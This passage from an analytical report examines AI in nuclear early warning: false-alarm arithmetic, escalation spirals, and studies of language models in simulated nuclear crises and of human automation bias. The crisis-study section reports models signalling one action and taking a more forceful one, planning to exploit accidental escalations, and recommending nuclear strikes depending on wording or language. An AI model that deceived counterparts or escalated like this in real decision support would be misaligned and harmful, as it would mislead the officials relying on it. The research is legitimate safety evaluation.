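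AI could ease the trade-off between detection and false alarms, but commanders would still decide how to use the improvement. If a filter removed 80 per cent of false tracks, they could leave the system's sensitivity unchanged and have far fewer false alarms, or raise it to catch fainter launches until false alarms returned to their old number. Schelling noted that improvements in warning are not always stabilising. If an innovation means that each further gain in detection brings more additional false alarms than it used to, both sides may end up accepting more false alarms than before.

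### Why rare events leave so little data

Nobody can directly measure the numbers in the example for nuclear war. Engineers have no real attack to learn from, so they must estimate the detection rate from test launches, space launches and simulations. Shaw and colleagues conclude that AI warning systems would need synthetic data, meaning artificial records of events that have not happened. One specialist they interviewed urged great care in creating and validating such data.

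False-alarm rates are also hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 a day, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm, and they would arguably have to start again after a major software update. It is even harder to establish how often satellites and radar make the same error. At that rate, the satellites would raise a false alarm about once every 27 years, so engineers would have almost no cases in which to check whether the radar repeated it. They can study the minor detections that officers dismiss every day, but serious false alarms may have different causes.

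The prior is the least well-supported number in the calculation, and no existing record could show which value is right. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper listed by Stanford University's security centre, warns that estimates may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, raising the peacetime prior tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, would raise the probability of an attack after one satellite warning from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

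### How two states can frighten each other

A wrong AI assessment could start a spiral of hostility between two states. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed in 1976 how leaders' biases in reading a rival's intentions can produce such a spiral from harmless beginnings.

In a hypothetical case with two states, Blue and Red, Blue's software misreads a Red exercise as preparation for an attack. Blue's commanders have doubts, but they scatter their bombers and send submarines to sea because precautions don't require much certainty. Red's satellites detect these movements correctly. Red's leaders know that they have threatened nobody, so they find it hard to believe that Blue is acting out of fear, and they move their mobile missiles out of garrison. Blue detects this correctly too, and concludes that its software's original assessment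 was right.

Blue's last step is a mistake in probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Red would move its missiles 90 per cent of the time if it planned an attack, and 1 per cent of the time in ordinary weeks without such a plan. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, seeing the missiles move would raise the chance that Red plans an attack to about 8 per cent. But if Red had no such plan and would still move them 60 per cent of the time because Blue's own alert frightened it, seeing them move would raise the chance only to about 0.15 per cent. To make that correction, analysts must know what their own forces have done and what Red could see of it. Fusion software cannot make the correction if it receives data only on foreign forces.

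Schelling doubted that mutual fear was enough to cause war between calculating opponents. He first examined the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In the simplest version in his book, peace is worth 1 to each side, winning by surprise is worth a smaller amount h, a simultaneous attack is worth 0 and being surprised is worth −h. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will attack exceeds 1 − h. If h is one half, that chance must exceed 50 per cent. If both sides know it is only 20 per cent, neither attacks, and neither has reason to worry that fear will lead the other to attack.

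The result changes when people act from nervousness, or when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A state that thinks an attack more likely will lower its threshold to avoid missing one. That raises its own chance of attacking by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to lower its threshold too. Schelling called this a "multiplier" and showed that the process can settle down or keep growing. If each side answers a one-point rise in the other's chance of attacking by mistake with a half-point rise in its own, an initial one-point rise in Blue's chance settles at about 1.3 points. If each answers with nine-tenths of a point, it settles at more than 5 points, and if each answers with a full point, it never settles.

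Both sides end up worse off than if they had kept their thresholds high. In one symmetrical version of the model, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems. That conclusion depends on strong assumptions and fails if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. Schelling also saw that an agreement on thresholds would be hard to enforce, because much depends on how long officers will wait to be sure, which an inspector cannot see. A threshold inside an AI system would be at least as hard to inspect, because engineers can change it overnight.

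### What AI could add to the spiral

AI could leave people less time to break the chain of escalation. SIPRI warns that fast, AI-driven warfare may rush decisions and make misperception and overreaction more likely. If Blue must respond before its radar can check the satellite warning, it has to act on a 1 per cent or 91 per cent probability of attack, depending on the prior. Red also has less time when it sees Blue respond sooner.

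Errors are harder to find when a model's reasoning is opaque. An officer who receives a report that an attack is likely can ask its author which sources it used. If a model cannot reliably explain its reasoning, the officer cannot tell whether its judgement rests on new evidence or on a mistaken report he has already read, so he cannot allow for an error the two share. SIPRI adds that even users who understand a system's logic may lack the time to examine its output. Shanahan fears that small errors could grow as one model's output becomes another's input.

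The most serious addition may be the fear that a rival's AI can find one's forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, land-based missiles and submarines, and that nuclear powers would have to assume a greater risk of losing them. This changes the losses weighed in the threshold formula. A state that expects to lose its weapons may feel it has to use them on much weaker evidence than a state whose submarines will survive, which can ignore a doubtful warning and still retaliate later. Shanahan thinks the danger would be especially serious if a rival combined such tracking with automated decisions or launches, and that the perception alone that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

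Whether a state has good reason to fear a disarming strike depends on its arsenal. SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker who has found submarines, silos and airbases must still destroy them. Smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI also thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Fear of a disarming strike can therefore influence a state's behaviour before any AI system has located its forces.

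### The case that AI would make warning safer

The same arithmetic can support using AI in early warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the argument, citing several earlier works, that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. It credits *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) with the point that AI can process huge amounts of data quickly. Schelling's trade-off applies to a given system, but a better system can reduce both errors. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the invented example to 1 in 100,000, officers would face a false alarm once in 270 years instead of once in 27. A peacetime warning would still probably be false, but there would be far fewer occasions for a dangerous response.

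Better detection also discourages attack, because a first strike is more likely to succeed when the victim fails to detect it. In Schelling's model, the gain from attacking shrinks as the victim's warning becomes more reliable. A government that trusts its sensors also has less reason to treat every odd signal as the start of a war.

AI might also give officers more time. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could shorten the warning time before an attack. If software identifies a launch two minutes sooner, officers can spend those minutes waiting for radar data. Most of that benefit disappears if their superiors demand an answer two minutes earlier. Shaw and colleagues argue that more sensors and better data fusion could reduce uncertainty in a crisis and leave more room for de-escalation, and the specialists they interviewed frequently mentioned more reliable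 warning as an opportunity.

People make mistakes, especially when tired or frightened. Software can apply the same criteria to the hundredth alarm of the night as to the first. A program that flagged when crew members contradicted the ship's data might have helped on the USS Vincennes. Shanahan, who is otherwise wary of AI near nuclear weapons, writes that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible".

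AI could also detect faulty sensors by comparing each one with nearby sensors and with its own past behaviour. It should catch patterns like the random 2s that a broken chip produced in June 1980. It might also recognise an ordinary breakdown during a crisis, when officers could otherwise assume that a satellite that suddenly stops transmitting had been hit first in an attack.

A wrong assessment of a rival's intentions is dangerous because the probability that a warning is real depends heavily on the prior, and a correct assessment is valuable for the same reason. If a model rightly identifies a rival's troop movements as a routine exercise, officers can lower the prior probability of an attack from 1 in 1,000 back to 1 in 1,000,000, and the probability that a satellite warning is real falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent.

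### When each side is right

The case for AI is strongest when its errors are independent of the existing sensors' errors, commanders use its accuracy to reduce false alarms, and they use the time it saves to check warnings. A track filter that leaves doubtful tracks on the operator's screen could meet all three conditions. An AI estimate of a rival's intentions is less likely to meet them, since it may draw on the same reports as the human analysts and there are too few comparable crises to test it. An adversary could also deceive several models at once, so engineers have to test for independence under attack as well as in normal use.

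Nuclear posture matters at least as much as the software. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, whereas France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI. France, China and India therefore have more time to discover a mistake, although short missile flight times reduce that time between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. A state with such forces can tolerate an imperfect warning system, with or without AI.

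The political situation also affects this balance. According to RAND, analysts generally assume that the risk of nuclear use is higher during a conventional conflict. That is also when a high prior expectation of attack makes false alarms most convincing. The risk of a nuclear attack without a preceding crisis is probably not significant, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. If so, reducing false alarms would probably improve safety more than catching the last 1 per cent of attacks.

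Some systems will serve both warning and targeting. A model that detects mobile launchers leaving their garrisons gives its owner better warning of an attack, but it also shows where the launchers are. The rival cannot easily tell which use the owner intends.

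## How language models behave in simulated crises

Since 2024, several research teams have tested LLMs in fictional crises. Most of the experiments make the model a head of state, or an adviser to one, and ask it to choose an action such as sanctions, a border raid or a nuclear strike. Few ask it to judge from evidence what a rival is doing, which is the task in early warning and crisis assessment. Even so, these experiments provide most of the public data on how LLMs handle a nuclear crisis.

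### The first experiments

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues simulated a 14-day crisis among eight invented nations. One LLM controlled all eight nations in each simulation. Every day each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack, and the researchers converted the choices into an escalation score. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and began the simulations with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Every model escalated, in no predictable pattern, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only model that its developer had not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

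Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarise two studies from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Shrivastava and colleagues let models describe their decisions in free text during a military crisis. Rewording the prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

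Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Later studies examined the same two problems, escalation and inconsistency, with newer models and more data.

### A nuclear tournament between models

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, the most detailed simulation so far. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

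In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility in writing. It then forecast the opponent's next action and rated its own confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each action but not its value on Payne's scale, which runs from −95 to 1,000.

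In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side passed the point on the scale where tactical nuclear use begins. Threats to destroy cities rank higher on the scale than tactical strikes, so this count may include games with threats but no use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one.

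No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, a withdrawal or surrender. Models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when games had a deadline, so testing it only without one would have made it seem restrained. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models and passed the threshold for nuclear use in only 17 per cent of its games. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it passed the threshold every time and won six out of eight.

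The rules of the game explain some of this. Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A concession therefore moved a player towards defeat. The prompts added to the pressure. In one, players were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive. Humans might also have refused to concede under these rules, but the tournament had no human players. GPT-5.2's change cannot be attributed to the deadlines alone, because in some of the scenarios with deadlines the player's state also faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

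### Reading accidents and forecasting a rival

The rule on accidents is one of two parts of the tournament that come close to threat assessment. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The software told only the side that had suffered the accident, so the opponent saw the action and had to work out the reason for it.

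Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this was useful. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 noted Claude's "consistent escalation bias", and Gemini attributed another to Claude's wish to avoid looking weak.

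Payne compares this to a well-known human error, explaining other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances were to blame. Blue and Red made the same mistake in the example of two states frightening each other. But the models may have been less wrong than he suggests, because in this tournament an unannounced jump usually was deliberate. In the middle of the scale, from nuclear demonstrations to limited nuclear use, Claude's actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. If, for example, 60 of those 70 percentage points were deliberate and 10 were accidents, an opponent that called every jump deliberate would have been right six times in seven. It would still have been wrong to ignore the chance of an accident, which matters a great deal if the response is a nuclear strike. Payne supports his finding with quotations but does not count how often models considered an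 accident, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The forecasts provide firmer numbers. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Accurate forecasts | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
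| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Limited border incursions score 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that forecast incursions and met all-out conventional war would count as accurate. Neighbouring nuclear actions are often more than 100 points apart, so a miss by a single step often counts as an error. Payne also does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, so it is unclear whether 66 per cent reflects skill.

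The last column matters most for warning. In about one forecast in nine, GPT-5.2 predicted a far milder action than the opponent took, such as deploying nuclear weapons when the opponent actually used one. The models stated their confidence in each forecast, but the paper does not report whether their confident forecasts were right more often than their doubtful ones. A commander would need to know this before relying on the models.

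Some of the worst forecasting errors came late in games with deadlines, when a model assumed its opponent would keep behaving as it had before. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took over 18 turns. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing again and forecast a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini raised the possibility that such false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast a threat rather than an attack.

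One scenario began by warning the player that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear first strike. Claude, playing against Gemini, pointed out that its background briefing rated the intelligence on this opponent as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on the warning could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their original positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, accepted the warning and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on one game for each model, against different opponents, and Claude later escalated and won.

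### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked models to make single decisions instead of playing whole games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on which of five options to choose: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or nuclear force. The team varied which state the model was advising and whether the prompt included extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. They gave every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffled the order of the options each time, and collected 380,560 answers.

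The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their escalation answers. Picking at random would have produced 40 per cent, because two of the five options were nuclear. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

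The models' inconsistency is more troubling than their averages. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. Gemini was the most consistent, giving the same answer in every run on 72 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek the least, at 25 per cent. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78 per cent were to prompts where at least one other run produced a non-nuclear answer, so an officer who received such advice could often have obtained a milder answer by asking again.

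Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness. A lower setting would probably have produced more agreement, but it could also hide that the model had no clear preference between, say, a conventional and a nuclear threat. Human experts might also disagree about these deliberately ambiguous scenarios, or change their own answers a week later. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison and no correct ones, so it cannot show how much inconsistency would be too much.

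The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on the added sentences. On average across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the state was North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

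Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between states a bias, because some may be appropriate. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers on China's behalf mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that treats North Korea differently may help an analyst judge what the country might do. But if the model is only repeating how English-language writers portray North Korea, its answer may mislead an analyst in a crisis, when North Korea's behaviour is in doubt. The benchmark cannot show whether the differences reflect how states actually behave or how writers portray them.

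An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found almost the reverse pattern. According to Elbaum and Panter, the models it tested were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. But that benchmark tested older models on general foreign policy, including intervention and alliances. The same model could well recommend more military intervention for the United States and more nuclear threats for North Korea.

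The fixed list of options also shaped the answers. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to escalation prompts and 39 per cent of answers to the others. Most of the alternatives the models proposed, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Real advisers routinely make such proposals, but the main test did not allow them.

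### Changing the prompt

Elbaum and Panter, who work at the Council on Foreign Relations, think fears about escalation are exaggerated. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried simple changes that any user could make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

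The study shows that a user can steer a model, but the evidence is limited to one model and ten runs per change. Nuclear actions fell to zero under the de-escalation prompt, but from an average of only 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six across all ten runs. Escalation still increased over the 14 days under every condition.

A lower score is also not always better. The simulation does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A prompt that makes a model favour de-escalation could also make it play down a real attack, and another user could write a prompt that makes it favour escalation. Two headquarters using the same model with different instructions may receive different advice about the same crisis.

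*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found hardly any escalation even without such prompts. Payne gave five models a choice between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. In the geopolitical scenarios, the options were to negotiate, match the rival's move or escalate. The models chose to escalate once in 720 usable answers to the English versions of these scenarios.

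The wording did affect the choice between the other two. In a maritime crisis, the models matched the rival's move in 75 per cent of answers when the prompt described what the state could lose, and in 45 per cent when it described what the state could gain. In a border dispute, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. People also tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In a dispute over a trade route, however, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and it disappeared when Payne removed the story and presented only the mathematics. The person who writes the prompt could therefore change the advice by describing the same odds as a threat or as an opportunity.

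The language used can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. When the state was already winning comfortably and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended one in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones.

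Using the scenario with the comfortable lead, Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Changing only the prompt's language had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but he could not inspect the training data.

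The instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although it contained no information about the game. Someone who added such a line to a template might not expect it to change the advice.

Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese lowered the launch rate in the winning position from 53 to 13 per cent, but French and Portuguese raised it to 100 per cent. French lowered Claude Sonnet's rate to zero. In Payne's 2025 experiment, 12 of 245 answers to the French version of the border dispute were choices to escalate, compared with none for the English version.

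### Why the results clash

LLMs seem to use nuclear weapons readily in some studies and almost never in others. Newer models do not explain the difference, because the same ones appear in studies with opposite results. Claude Sonnet 4 was in the 2025 experiment, where the models escalated once in 720 English answers, and in the tournament, where it passed the threshold for nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2.

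| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a short scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Threshold passed in 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Threshold passed in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a nuclear strike is certain to win | 93% to 100% of answers |

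Models use nuclear weapons more often when the task rewards it more. In Touchent's game, a strike carried no penalty and, according to the prompt, the leadership expected to win. He presented the task as a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The high rates of nuclear use may therefore reflect how models play board games more than how they would advise a government.

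Comparing a share of games with a share of choices also exaggerates the gap. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides, so even a rare choice was likely to appear at some point. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. With a 10 per cent chance, 96 per cent would. Payne's figures imply that models passed the threshold in between 4 and 11 per cent of their choices. That is still higher than in the benchmark, but much closer to it than comparing 95 per cent with 2 per cent suggests.

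A model that recommends a nuclear strike once in a hundred answers may look safe when tested on single questions. But if several headquarters consulted it every hour during a long crisis, it would probably recommend a strike to at least one of them.

None of these rates is therefore a fixed property of a model. The best-supported finding across the different study designs is that a model's advice can change with the wording, the language or the deadline, or when the model is run again, even when the strategic facts stay the same. This is a serious weakness in a decision-support system. The evidence that LLMs generally favour nuclear war is much weaker, because it comes mostly from tasks whose rules rewarded escalation.

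### Choosing an action and assessing evidence

A model may be good at working out what is happening but poor at advising what to do, or the reverse. Apart from the forecasts in Payne's tournament, these experiments give the model the facts and ask for a decision. An analyst has to decide which reports to believe, notice when two of them come from the same source, and estimate the chance that an attack is coming. None of these studies gives a model a mix of true and false reports and checks what probability it assigns to an attack.

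Research on how LLMs handle such evidence has barely started. *GeopoliticalQA* (October 2026) said it was unclear how reliably LLMs could answer questions about geopolitical intelligence reports, and its researchers knew of no earlier benchmark for this. Its benchmark contains 415 reports and 5,525 questions with answers drawn from the reports. It tests whether a model can find information in a report, which a useful summary requires, but a model could score perfectly while repeating errors in the reports.

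*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to crisis assessment. It asked models for the probabilities of events in a conflict that was still under way, and compared the answers with what had happened by a cut-off date. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models did best on the conflict's economic consequences, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.5 for a model that answered 50 per cent to every question.

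This scoring method rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A model that answers 70 per cent has an expected gap of 0.42, while one that answers 100 per cent has an expected gap of 0.30 and so gets the better score. The researchers acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results. A commander in a warning centre would need the more accurate answer, 70 per cent, to see that there is still a substantial chance of being wrong.

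The public experiments also used general-purpose models with no access to secret information. A system built for an intelligence service would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the underlying model. It could be more consistent because its engineers had kept the prompts and temperature constant, or it could have faults that no outsider has seen. The experiments leave out the official who reads the model's answer and may accept, question or ignore it.

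## How people respond to machine warnings and advice

People can respond badly to a machine warning by acting on a wrong one, which is when it does the most harm, or by ignoring a correct one, which makes it useless. Two recent experiments suggest different answers about which mistake people are likely to make. In one, almost a third of the participants whose AI system had previously been reliable launched a simulated nuclear strike when it gave them mistaken advice. In the other, American officer cadets seldom followed an AI's wrong advice. Neither experiment tested serving officers in a warning centre.

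### A false warning from a trusted system

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people faced a situation like Stanislav Petrov's, with a computer warning of an attack that other information made doubtful. They worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications, and then had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

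Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments presented as the output of an LLM trained on military data, although Tao had chosen their contents. One group's assessments roughly matched the outcomes of the first four crises, while the other group's included one plainly excessive warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the AI assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

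Of the people who had seen only good assessments, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of the group without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages match 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. Because the groups were so small, the true rate for the first group could plausibly be between 19 and 48 per cent.

Participants had been told that the AI used the same 25 indicators they could see, so its warning contained no new evidence. They had reason to follow it only if they thought it interpreted the indicators better than they did. Four good assessments are weak support for that belief, because a system that is wrong one time in five would still get four in a row right 41 per cent of the time.

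Tao found that seeing a failure in training stopped people from following a bad warning, and concludes that it protects against automation bias. But people who had stopped listening to the AI would also have ignored the bad warning, and they would ignore a correct one that they could not confirm themselves. To distinguish healthy doubt from algorithm aversion, Tao would have needed another crisis in which the AI correctly spotted something that people tend to miss.

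The experiment also fits a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better warning software may therefore make its users less watchful. In Tao's experiment, people who trusted the AI were about three and a half times as likely to launch on a bad warning as people who had seen it fail. At that ratio, a more reliable system would still be safer if it produced fewer than about three-tenths as many bad warnings as the less reliable one.

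The study's main weakness is that no group received the same advice from a human. Participants might have followed a confident intelligence officer just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advisers in general. The participants were also unlike a warning crew, since 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise and only 9 per cent had a military affiliation. Tao thinks the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Officials might check more carefully when millions of lives are at stake, but they would also be under more stress, face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and perhaps have years of good experience with the system.

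Tao gave the same survey to two LLMs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to ask one LLM to check another's assessment after showing it the answer. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited only the indicators in its explanation, not the AI's advice. An officer reading that explanation would have thought that two systems had reached the same conclusion independently.

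### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

The second line of research began with a larger and simpler experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants practised on five aircraft and learned after each whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After most of these answers, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

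Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But their measure counts every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how open people were to advice rather than how often they made mistakes.

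People who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who had identified all five.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. (The paper gives two sets of figures, 14 against 23 per cent in its summary tables and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent in the text, without explaining the difference.)

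The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. By the lower set of figures, the cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst, which makes the lack of a human adviser in Tao's experiment a more serious gap.

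Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice in this experiment was right only about half the time, however it was described, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. The cadets could not have known this. Their response shows that they take claims about testing seriously, which would help them if the claims were true but make them easier to mislead if a supplier had exaggerated.

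| | Comparable civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias: changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion: did not follow the AI's correct advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

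Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, about the number expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of these, or 258. They classed 229 trials as aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and the cadet sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore unreliable.

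The lower automation bias among cadets is better supported, though their skill may explain part of it. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores, based on five aircraft, measure skill only roughly. On the other hand, the simple comparison may understate how much better the cadets resisted bad advice, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often at first. If practice scores carried over to the test, civilians gave up a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and cadets about 11 per cent.

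It is harder to say why they did, because the two groups differed in more than their training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were all at one American academy, West Point, and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. West Point selects its students as well as teaching them about AI, so the cadets may already have differed from the civilians when they arrived. The cadets were keener on AI in some ways and more likely to call it exciting, but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause but say they cannot prove it.

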